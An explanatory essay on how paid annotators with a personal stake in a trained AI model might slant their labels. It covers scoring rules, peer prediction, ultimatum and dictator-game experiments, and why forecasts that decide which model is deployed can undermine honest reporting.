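# When annotators care about the trained model more than their pay

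## What does it mean for an annotator to have a stake in the model?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on the judgments of annotators, people hired to compare answers, rate them, or forecast how others will judge them. The developer, who collects these reports and decides what to train or release, pays the annotators and sometimes adds a bonus for good work. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes under which an annotator earns the most by telling the truth. Nearly all of these schemes assume that she wants the money and doesn't care what the developer does with her reports.

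Annotators may care about more than their pay. An annotator may want the model to favor her politics, refuse certain requests, or be released at all. In experiments, some people have given up pay to shape an AI. An annotator's stake is the amount of money it is worth to her, apart from any pay, for the model to behave one way rather than another. Whether an affordable payment can outweigh that stake depends on how large the stake is, how much her report can change the model, and how much pay she loses by lying.

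### How judgments become behavior

In a common task the annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the one she prefers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe two routes from such labels to a finished model. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fits a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score, so that the scores reproduce the labels as well as possible. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

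probability of preferring A to B = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In the other route, direct preference optimization, the developer skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the labeled pairs themselves.

Each label slightly changes the model's later behavior. If annotators keep picking answers that don't take sides on a political question, the chatbot will tend to decline to take sides more often. An annotator's influence is how much her labels change the model's behavior or the decision to deploy it. This influence is usually small in a large data set, but having many annotators does not guarantee this. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that under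 one published training method, a single labeler can, in the worst case, ruin the result for everyone else by overstating her preference on a feature that matters to nobody, herself included.

Annotators are paid for labeling, before anyone knows how the model will turn out. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic says that it engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it will use only platforms that share its belief in fair compensation. The clause contains no formula linking pay to answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes current quality control as an honor code or cumbersome expert checking. It analyzes a simple alternative in which the developer pays a fixed base, plus a bonus if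 the annotator passes a test on golden questions, which look like ordinary items but have answers the developer already knows with high certainty. The paper defines the annotator's utility as the value of her pay minus the cost of her effort, with no term for the trained model.

### Forecasts, which the developer can check

Payment theory is at its cleanest for forecasts. Suppose the developer asks for the probability r of some event and later records the outcome O, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A scoring rule is a formula that turns r and O into a payment. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is strictly proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting her true belief and by no other report. The oldest example is the quadratic rule of 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025),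 in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit its inventor, Brier, as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Written as a payment, it is

pay = b[1 − (O − r)²]

where b is the most she can earn. Say she believes that the event has probability q. With probability q it happens and she falls short of b by b(1 − r)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and she falls short by br². Her expected shortfall is therefore

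b[q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²] = b[q(1 − q) + (r − q)²]

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and she can do nothing about it. The second term vanishes only when r = q. So a misreport of size d costs her b times d² on average, whichever way she lies and whatever she believes. (Gneiting and Raftery score the probabilities of both outcomes, which doubles the figure.)

With b at $10 and a belief of 60%, an annotator earns $7.60 on average by reporting honestly, $7.50 by reporting 70%, and $6.70 by reporting 90%. But if the developer paid b[1 − |O − r|], without the square, the annotator would expect more for claiming to be certain ($6.00) than for reporting honestly ($5.20).

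Squaring the error also makes small lies almost free. In the example, shading the report by ten points costs a dime, and shading it by one point costs a tenth of a cent. Other strictly proper rules have the same problem. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) observe in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that the penalty under a proper score flattens out as the report approaches the true belief, so even a weak outside motive is stronger than the pay when the report is close to that belief.

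### Preferences, which nobody can check

The developer can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but a preference has no outcome to check it against, and no true label either, because two annotators may legitimately prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues add that the finished model's performance is a late and noisy measure of any one person's work, because it depends on every annotator's work.

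Peer prediction is the main attempt to fill this gap. The developer pays each annotator according to how her report relates to other annotators' reports. Miller and colleagues published the original method in 2005. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarizes it, the developer scores an annotator's report by how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and expects the others to be honest, honesty earns the most, even though nobody ever learns the truth. This requires an annotator's impression to carry some information about her peer's. Otherwise, she does at least as well by always giving the same answer. Honesty is also only one of several stable patterns, and annotators who all ignore the content can earn just as much.

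*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a version for comparisons. Suppose an annotator reports that answer A is better than answer B. The developer looks up one peer who compared a third answer, C, with B, and another who compared C with A. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. The developer therefore pays her more if the first peer chose C over B, and less if the second chose C over A. If she had reported that B was better, these adjustments would be reversed. Chen, Feng and Yu proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which all annotators follow the same strategy pays better. The one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they think pays equally well.

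Paying for plain agreement with a peer is simpler, but it can teach people to hide minority views. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reviewer who thinks a submission is weak but reports "acceptable" because she expects her peers to pass nearly everything. They prove that paying for agreement on rankings rewards honesty if, given everything the reviewer knows, each of her true comparisons is more likely than not to match a peer's. This condition is plausible when reviewers all perceive the same underlying order of quality with some noise, but much less plausible for an annotator who knows that her taste in political answers is rare.

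None of this accounts for an annotator's stake in the model. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees assume an annotator's utility is linear in her score. Their paper and the 2026 ranking paper offer a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives her at least as good a chance as dishonesty of reaching any given level of pay. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, cautious or not, but only if their utility depends on pay alone. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer prediction model that handles incentives from outside the mechanism. Shared stakes would make the problem worse, since annotators who all want the same slant will agree with one another, and paying for agreement then does little to discourage them.

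### Pay plus stake

The repair to the utility model is short:

utility = pay + S × A

Here A is either how often the model does the thing in question, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), or the probability that the model is deployed. S is the annotator's stake, the dollar value to her of moving A from 0 to 1, and it is negative if she wants less of the behavior. Treating this value as linear in A is a simplification, which implies that moving A from 0 to 0.5 is worth half of S to her.

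Wüthrich and colleagues use this form in an example about flood barriers. A city decides how much to spend on the barriers by asking experts how likely a flood is. An expert with ties to a construction company gains from every dollar the city spends, while one who owns property that the barriers would devalue loses. A bribe that grows with the spending enters the formula in the same way. Work on model training has used similar forms. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) value a model by the average reward a group would give its outputs, minus what the group has to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave money out, so their labelers care only about the trained model.

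Honesty is still the annotator's best choice when every misreport would lose her at least as much in pay as it gains her through the model. Under the quadratic rule, this means b × d² must be at least S times the resulting change in A for every misreport. The condition holds if she has no stake, if she has no influence, or if her honest report already gets her all she can get, as when she wants a high number and believes the event is certain. It can also hold when the decision depends on a cutoff, provided her belief is so far from the cutoff that reporting a number on the other side would lose her more pay than the stake is worth.

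The payment fails to make honesty the annotator's best choice when the behavior A responds smoothly to her report and she has room to shift that report in the direction she favors. If each unit of report shifts A by k, a lie of size d in that direction gains her S × k × d and costs her b × d² in pay, so any lie smaller than S × k / b leaves her better off. Raising b shrinks that range but never eliminates it. A developer who knows S can change the payment to cancel it. Otherwise, the developer can at best keep the lies small.

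### What a stake is not

Developers mostly worry about careless annotators, who affect the data differently from annotators with a stake in the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a careless annotator as one who flips a coin on some share of the items to save effort. Coin flips weaken a majority preference without reversing it: if attentive annotators prefer answer A 80% of the time and half of all labels are coin flips, A still wins 65% of the labels. Annotators who slant their labels toward a goal shift the data in one direction, and enough of these labels can turn a minority view into the majority in the data. Remedies for carelessness also work poorly against slanted labels. An annotator with a political stake can answer the clear-cut golden questions correctly and slant her answers to the contested ones. If she does so consistently, comparing her answers with one another will not expose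 her.

Unconscious bias skews the data in a similar way for a different reason. An annotator may rate answers that echo her own politics as more accurate without noticing. She reports her belief truthfully, but the belief is wrong. Paying more for accuracy may get her to check her ratings again, but it can't correct dishonesty, because she isn't lying. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this bias from deliberate misreporting. The two can also occur together, since someone who wants a model released may well persuade herself that it is good.

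When a developer asks for preferences, annotators do nothing wrong by wanting the model to behave a certain way, because that is what the developer asked about. Two annotators who disagree over a political answer can both be truthful, and the developer still faces the hard problem of how to weigh their views, which paying for honesty won't solve. Exaggeration, however, is a problem. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, mention a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the average toward her true rating. Sun and colleagues proved that the incentive to misreport is nearly universal under training rules that maximize the groups' total satisfaction and charge nothing. A group that sees some value in every output, but likes some more than others, can gain by understating the value of its least favorite, whatever the other groups report.

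Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a truthful annotator answers somewhat at random, with odds that follow from her preferences. A strategic labeler answers with the odds that would follow from preferences other than her own. The researchers distinguish her from the adversary in research on corrupted data, who flips labels to do damage. The strategic labeler wants a model that suits her, and if she also values money, pay can change how she labels.

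### A running example in two versions

A developer wants to know whether a certain kind of answer to political questions is fair. An expert panel will later rule it fair (O = 1) or unfair (O = 0), whatever the model does in the meantime. The developer can therefore score every forecast of the ruling with the quadratic rule.

In the averaging version, 1,000 annotators each report a probability that the panel will call the answer fair, and the model gives the answer with a probability equal to the average report. Each annotator values having the model always give the answer, rather than never, at $1,000. Her report makes up a thousandth of the average, so raising it from 0 to 1 is worth $1 to her through the model, and raising it by 0.1 is worth ten cents. With b at $10, exaggerating by 0.1 also costs her ten cents, and any smaller exaggeration gains her more than it costs. One annotator's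 exaggeration barely changes the average, but all 1,000 have the same reason to exaggerate, and if they all do so by the same amount, the average moves by that amount.

In the threshold version there is one annotator, and the developer deploys the model if her forecast is at least 0.5. Deployment is worth $300 to her. Raising her forecast from 0.30 to 0.40 now has no effect on the decision, because only crossing the cutoff, as in going from 0.49 to 0.50, gets the model deployed. With b at $10, even if she is certain the panel will call the answers unfair, reporting 0.5 costs her $2.50 and gains her $300.

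## Do people give up money to shape an AI?

An annotator's stake in the trained model threatens her honesty only if she is willing to lose pay over it. The most direct evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Rejecting a low offer means giving up money for fairness, and researchers can test whether people do it more often when an AI is learning from them.

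### Rejecting unfair offers

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, reported two such experiments with recruits from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Every participant played the responder. In each of 24 rounds, she saw a proposal for dividing $10 that would give her $1 to $6. Half of the proposals came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair. At the end, they paid each participant a fixed wage plus 5% of her earnings from one randomly chosen round.

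The researchers recruited 217 people for the first experiment and excluded four. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 participants, the control group, heard nothing about training. The people training the AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01) but accepted fair offers about as often. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations in how often participants accepted unfair offers, a modest effect.

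Self-interest could explain this, since participants may have rejected low offers just to get better ones in the follow-up session. The bonus in that session was 15%, so a participant who taught the AI to offer her $5 instead of $2 would gain 45 cents if the researchers drew that round.

The second experiment, with 339 recruits, tested that explanation. One group of 127 again trained an AI they expected to meet. A second group of 107 learned that they would never meet the AI they were training, but that other participants would. The control group had 101 people. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each), by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.69). Both also rejected somewhat more of the fair offers, probably because they were less willing to accept $4. So people gave up money even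 when the benefit went to strangers. Treiman and colleagues note that participants may still have had a selfish motive, hoping that other people were training a fair AI for them in return.

The webcam picture also complicates the comparison, because only the training groups saw it and it may have made them feel watched. People who feel watched may enforce a fairness norm more strictly, whether or not an AI is learning from them.

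### Calculation or habit?

The same researchers repeated the result in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. It reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited them back to play again and told them their responses would not train anything this time. Those who had trained the AI before still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit.

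This is hard to reconcile with the formula that adds a stake to an annotator's pay. Rejecting an offer can't shape an AI once no AI is learning, so someone who had been rejecting offers only for that purpose should go back to taking the money. If she doesn't, some of her earlier rejections may not have been attempts to shape the AI either. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and Kool himself told WashU that people might not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

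*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants trained an AI to act as a responder. In a follow-up session, the AI would answer proposals made by the participant who trained it or by other people. A participant who cared only about money and was training the AI for her own later proposals should have accepted every low offer, because she would collect the money now and could later make low offers to an AI that had learned to accept them. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

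The experiments don't rule out that people were deliberately trying to shape the AI, since someone who had thought it through and wanted an AI that refuses unfair offers would have made the same choices. Both explanations are discouraging for a developer who hopes a bonus will make annotators honest, because people acting on intuition may not weigh the bonus carefully, while those deliberately shaping the AI have already decided to give it up.

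*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), the newest study in the series, suggests that the effect may come from a minority of people. Participants could choose whether their data would train an AI, and some could also read an explanation of how it would be used for future participants. Most opted in, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, but those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, long and short explanations produced similar reading times and similar changes in behavior.

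Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, an average over all participants can hide the difference between a few people who act on their stake in the AI and many who don't. The earlier experiments reminded participants of the training in every round, which made it much harder to ignore than a consent form does. A working annotator knows that her labels train a model, but she may think about it no more than most people think about the terms they agree to online.

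### One trainer among many

In the 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues did not vary how much each participant's choices counted. An annotator whose labels are a tiny share of the data may care less about shaping the model. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) tested this in *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, published in the European Economic Review. Economists use "pivotality" to mean how much one person's choice determines the result. The detailed numbers are in an earlier working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022).

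The researchers had students play the dictator game online. In this game, one player chooses how to divide money and the other has no say. After both members of a pair had earned points by doing tedious tasks, the dictator made 30 choices between a selfish and an altruistic way of dividing points. The selfish option gave the dictator at least as much as the altruistic one. A standard machine-learning algorithm then learned from the choices and made a 31st decision on its own, which accounted for half of a pair's total payoff. The dictators knew from the start that their choices would serve as training data. The researchers varied whose choices trained the algorithm and whose money it then divided.

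| Choices used for training | Pay the algorithm decided | Dictators | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | Her own pair's | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator's alone | Another pair's | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| The dictator's and one other's | Both pairs' | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator's and 99 others' | Her own pair's | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |

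The last column covers only the rounds in which the selfish option was strictly better for the dictator and strictly worse for the other player. Dictators who were one of 100 trainers chose selfishly about 9 percentage points more often overall (p = 0.025) than those who trained the algorithm alone for their own pair, and 14 points more often when interests conflicted (p = 0.019). With just one other trainer, the increases were nearly the same, at 7 points overall (p = 0.045) and 14 points when interests conflicted (p = 0.010).

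Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much the dictators cared about the other player's money. They assumed that a dictator tries to maximize

(1 − w) × her own payoff + w × the other player's payoff

where the weight w can differ depending on whether she is ahead or behind. When the dictator was ahead, w was about 0.39 for people who trained the algorithm alone for their own pair. It was about 0.25 for those who were one of two or one of 100. When she was behind, w fell from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

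Two things could explain why people became more selfish when others joined the training. First, if 99 other people also train the algorithm, the dictator's choices barely affect what she earns from its decision, so she may take more now to make up for the loss. Second, she may feel less to blame for what the algorithm does, which gives her an excuse to take more.

The treatment in which a dictator trained the algorithm for another pair distinguishes between these explanations. Her choices had no effect on her own later pay, but they alone determined how the algorithm would treat two other people. These dictators chose the selfish option 70.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as people training an algorithm for themselves. If the lost income had made people selfish, they should have behaved like those who were one of 100. The researchers therefore attribute the change to responsibility.

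With about 30 dictators in each group, this evidence is weaker than it looks. The standard errors are close to 3 points per group, so the data are also consistent with a true difference of up to about 8 points between people training for themselves and people training for another pair. The comparison between dictators who trained for another pair and those who were one of 100 is more convincing. Neither group could do much about its own later pay, yet their shares of selfish choices differ by more than 8 points, a little over two standard errors. This supports the researchers' explanation, though a replication with a larger sample would be useful.

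"Incentives" in this argument means only the dictator's own money. An annotator with a stake in the model also has less to gain from a costly choice when her influence is small, and she might take the money for that reason without needing an excuse. But the results don't fit this account very well either. Cutting a dictator's share of the training data from 100% to 50% made her noticeably more selfish, while the dictators with a 1% share behaved much like those with 50%. If people weighed the money against their actual influence, the second drop should have mattered too. It seems that having anyone else to share the responsibility with was enough. For developers, this would mean that putting annotators in a large pool makes them less willing to sacrifice pay for the model, but that the size of the pool matters less than the formula implies. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because dictators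 who shared the training with one other person also affected that person's pair.)

Dictators also showed no sign of trying to counterbalance one another. The researchers asked them to predict what an algorithm trained on the relevant dictators' choices would do. When two dictators trained the algorithm, those who expected it to make more selfish decisions also made more selfish choices themselves, even though a generous person could have done the most good by choosing generously to offset the other trainer's selfishness. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people assume that others are like them.

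A companion experiment, *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and intergenerational responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), tested whether people behave better when their choices affect those who come later. Dictators trained an algorithm that would also divide money for future participants. Knowing this did not by itself make them more generous, and neither did giving them a share of the future participants' earnings. They chose equal splits more often only when they risked being harmed by the algorithm's later choices themselves.

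This is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum experiments, in which people gave up as much for strangers as for themselves. The difference may arise because rejecting an unfair offer also punishes the person who made it, which many people find satisfying in itself, while a generous dictator gets no such satisfaction. The sums also differed. The students earned €14.25 on average for about 45 minutes, so generosity could cost them real money.

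### A nickel's worth of fairness

The participants in the 2023 ultimatum experiments gave up very little money. If the six amounts came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer lowered her expected bonus from 17.5 cents to 12.5 cents. Her fixed wage for the six-minute task was about 85 cents. Rejecting a single unfair offer could cost her at most 15 cents, and only if the researchers happened to draw that round.

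Treiman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest raising the reward to look for a threshold at which money outweighs the wish to train a fair AI. Earlier research found that people accept more unfair offers as the sums rise. An experiment with higher rewards would come close to measuring, in dollars, how much people care about training a fair AI. The existing experiments show that for some people it is worth more than a few cents, but not how much more.

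But an annotator willing to give up even a few cents can tell small lies. Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of $10, exaggerating a forecast by seven percentage points costs her only about five cents on average. Exaggerating by forty points would cost her $1.60, and these experiments provide no evidence that their participants would have paid that much. They also don't show that someone who gives up five cents once, in a short online study, would do it on each of several hundred items in a working week.

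Fairness is also an unusually uncontroversial cause. Most people agree that keeping $9 out of $10 is unfair, so nearly everyone who wanted to influence the AI pushed it in the same direction, and many developers would be happy with the result. Annotators who care about abortion or immigration would push the AI in opposite directions. They might also care much more about those issues than participants did about fairness, and some people refuse to trade certain values for money at all. Treiman and colleagues suggest future work on whether people would train an AI to agree with their own beliefs.

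The participants may not have misreported anything. Because they were trying to train an AI, their choices give a developer a distorted picture of how people respond to low offers in everyday life, but may show more truthfully how people think an AI should behave. An annotator who forecasts a panel's ruling can misreport what she believes the ruling will be. Participants in these games weren't asked for such a belief, so the games measure people's willingness to pay for influence but not their willingness to lie for it.

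### Working annotators

Theoretical work tends to assume that annotators try to steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their strategic labelers reflect how people really behave, but they offer this as a premise. Evidence from people who label data for a living is scarce.

The clearest case from 2025 or 2026 is an anonymous contractor quoted in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September 2026 report by Cox for the news site 404 Media. The contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, sometimes picked the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times was inattentive and chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. The deliberate mislabeling was meant to damage the model rather than to give it a particular slant, and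 the article doesn't mention any lost pay. Having little influence weakens an annotator's motive to steer a model, but it can also make a bad label feel harmless.

The rest of Cox's report is about contractors who lost their jobs for having AI do their work. According to internal documents, reviewers should judge the overall pattern rather than rely on AI detection software. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. None of these signs would expose a careful annotator with a political slant.

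Annotators have reasons to care about the models they train. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Of these, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% their own. Three quarters worried about AI spreading disinformation, and nearly half about its use to suppress free speech. The survey didn't establish whether any of them changed their labels as a result. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations. For workers in that position, the risk of getting caught and losing the job may matter far more than any accuracy bonus.

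In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Those users gave up no pay and saw the effect of their efforts almost at once, whereas a typical annotator would have to give up pay to steer a model and would wait longer to see the effect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some activists now want to corrupt the data that chatbots learn from, but they are also outsiders rather than paid labelers.

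Other research does find political slant in labels, but no sign that it is intentional. *Whose truth is it anyway* describes a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands and a close replication in the United States, in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge could affect how they judged political stances.

Mere inconsistency can also distort labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two data sets of the kind developers use to train chatbots. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute much of this to people who have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot.

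To find out how common deliberate slanting is, researchers would have to adapt the experiment Treiman and colleagues ran with responders and $10 to working annotators and contested questions. They would tell only some annotators that a model will learn from their answers, vary how much pay annotators lose by slanting those answers, and compare the labels.

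## Why does paying for accurate forecasts fail when the forecast decides what is deployed?

The quadratic rule works only if the developer can compare a forecast with what happened. In the running example it always can, because the panel gives its ruling whatever the model does. But developers also want to know what will happen if they deploy a particular model, for example whether it will get through its first year without a serious safety incident. If the developer asks about two candidate models, A and B, and then deploys A, nobody finds out how B would have done. Whatever chance of success an annotator gave B, nothing that happens later can show that her forecast for B was wrong.

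When a forecast decides what is deployed, paying for accuracy can fail even if annotators have no stake in the model. Most of the theory is about advisers who want only money, and it shows that they can sometimes earn more by misleading the developer.

### Talking down the better option

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In a decision market, the organizer opens a separate prediction market for each option, chooses the option with the best final forecast, and cancels the other markets. In the version theorists usually study, traders take turns revising a public forecast. Each trader earns her forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score, so she gains by moving the forecast toward the truth and loses by moving it away.

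*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit the canceled markets. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar market. She earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast.

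So she corrects the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 and falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit. The company then invests in solar, and she expects to earn b × (1/3)² for her correction, or $1.11 if b is $10. She loses no money by lying about wind, because the company cancels the wind market. The company ends up with a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

A trader can sometimes profit by changing the decision just by leaving a forecast uncorrected. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) gives an example in which a lender can make only one loan, and the market puts the chance of repayment at 80% for one borrower and 60% for another. A trader believes the true figures are 90% and 89%. If she corrects both forecasts, the first borrower gets the loan and she expects to earn 10 cents, again with b at $10. If she leaves the first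 forecast alone and raises the second to 89%, the second borrower gets the loan and she expects to earn 84 cents. The one forecast she changed is now accurate, but the lender has chosen the slightly worse borrower.

### The rule "take the option with the best forecast"

Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that the same thing can happen with a single forecaster and no market, when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works through a version of Othman and Sandholm's example with the quadratic rule. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of success and model B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster gets A deployed and earns $7.50 on average. If she instead reports 20% for A and the true 25% for B, the developer deploys B and she earns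 about $8.13 on average. Her forecast for B will look perfectly calibrated when the developer later checks it.

She gains because B is easier to predict. An honest forecaster still earns less than the full payment, by b × q(1 − q) on average, where q is now the model's true chance of success. When her forecasts decide which model the developer deploys, she can earn more by steering the developer toward a model whose chance is further from 50%. She would even prefer a model with a 5% chance of success, which earns her $9.53, to one with a 70% chance, which earns her $7.90.

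Othman and Sandholm proved that, under this decision rule, no payment formula that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the developer learns the best option and its true chance of success. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that such a formula would be useful because the developer wouldn't have to state how good or bad every possible outcome is. Formulas that pay more for success than for failure can lead the forecaster to get the best option chosen and to report its chance of success honestly, but they can't give her a positive reason to be honest about the other options. No formula can do that if the developer picks one option with certainty.

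Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that if the forecaster's report can influence the choice at all, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee an honest forecast even for the option the developer takes.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly the best choice only if the developer gives every option some chance, whatever the forecasts turn out to be. Suppose that after certain forecasts the developer would never deploy model B. Two traders who agree about everything except B then expect the same pay from any given report, so the same report is best for both of them. It can't be the honest report for both. (With a single adviser there are exceptions, but Chen and colleagues think they are too rare to be useful.)

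Chen and colleagues also showed how to pay forecasters when every option has some chance of being chosen. The developer divides the score for the option it chose by the probability of choosing it. If it deploys the favorite 99% of the time and the other model 1% of the time, it multiplies the second model's score by 100 when it deploys that model. The 1% and the 100 cancel out, so on average an adviser earns as much as if the developer had tested both models and scored both forecasts. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one exam question per student. Students will study for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

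Getting honest forecasts this way is expensive. If the better model is worth $1 million more to the developer, deploying the worse one 1% of the time costs $10,000 on average, and with b at $10 a single forecast may earn $1,000. Lowering the probability to one in a million would cut the average loss from bad deployments to $1, but a single forecast could then earn $10 million, and a trader who made the forecast worse would owe the difference in scores multiplied by a million. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) cites these large swings in payments and worst-case losses as a reason to look for another method.

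The developer must also be willing to follow through on a random choice. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random. A developer that believed a model was dangerous would be unlikely to deploy it just because it was randomly selected. Advisers who expect the developer to back out have no reason to be honest about the dangerous model.

### Ways to keep taking the best option

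York and colleagues avoid the lottery by collecting all reports at the same time. They designed their scheme for lenders in poor countries who ask villagers which of their neighbors would repay a loan. A villager doesn't know what the others will report, so she has to assume that any borrower might get a loan and any of her forecasts might count, and the lender doesn't need to randomize. The scheme works only if, roughly, she can't be sure of blocking a loan by herself, so it doesn't help with a single adviser. It would presumably also fail if villagers shared their reports beforehand.

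York and colleagues also show that paying for forecasts only when an option goes ahead can give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose a lender approves loans above a 60% chance of repayment, and its only recommender believes that a borrower has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, the lender refuses the loan and she earns nothing. If she reports 61%, she expects to earn $6.94 under the quadratic rule. The lender can remove this incentive by paying her a flat $7.60 when it refuses a loan, which is what she would expect to earn from an honest forecast of 60%. A developer would create the same incentive if it paid red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) for their forecasts only when it released the model.

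Wang and Pfeiffer replace the outcome with a proxy, which is something the developer can observe whatever it decides. In their simplest scheme, the developer has private evidence about how good an option is, and pays advisers for predicting that evidence instead of the final result. The developer can then score the forecasts without deploying anything, so it is free to take the best option every time. A developer without its own evidence can get it from one adviser, whom it pays a share of its profit, or from two advisers, whom it pays by peer prediction. Those who supply the proxy must not collude with those who forecast it. In the running example, the panel's ruling is such a proxy.

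Proxies weaken the penalty for lying, however. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence is favorable two times out of three if the option is good and one time out of three if it is bad. Raising the probability that the option is good from 0% to 100% therefore raises the probability of favorable evidence only from 33% to 67%. A lie about the option shifts the forecast of the evidence by a third as much, so under the quadratic rule it reduces expected pay by a ninth as much.

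Boeken and colleagues suggest a method for developers who can observe many outcomes after deployment. The developer estimates the true success rate from those outcomes and pays the forecaster according to how close her forecast is to that rate, with a correction for sampling error. This removes the shortfall of q(1 − q), so she no longer earns more from predictable options, but she still has no positive reason to be honest about the model the developer doesn't deploy.

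Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. With two, each earns her own score for the chosen option minus her rival's score. Steering the developer toward an easy option raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. The developer judges each option by the more favorable of its two forecasts and takes the option that looks best. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the developer takes the best option and both forecasters report its chances honestly. He also proved that, among formulas that treat all outcomes alike, all options alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

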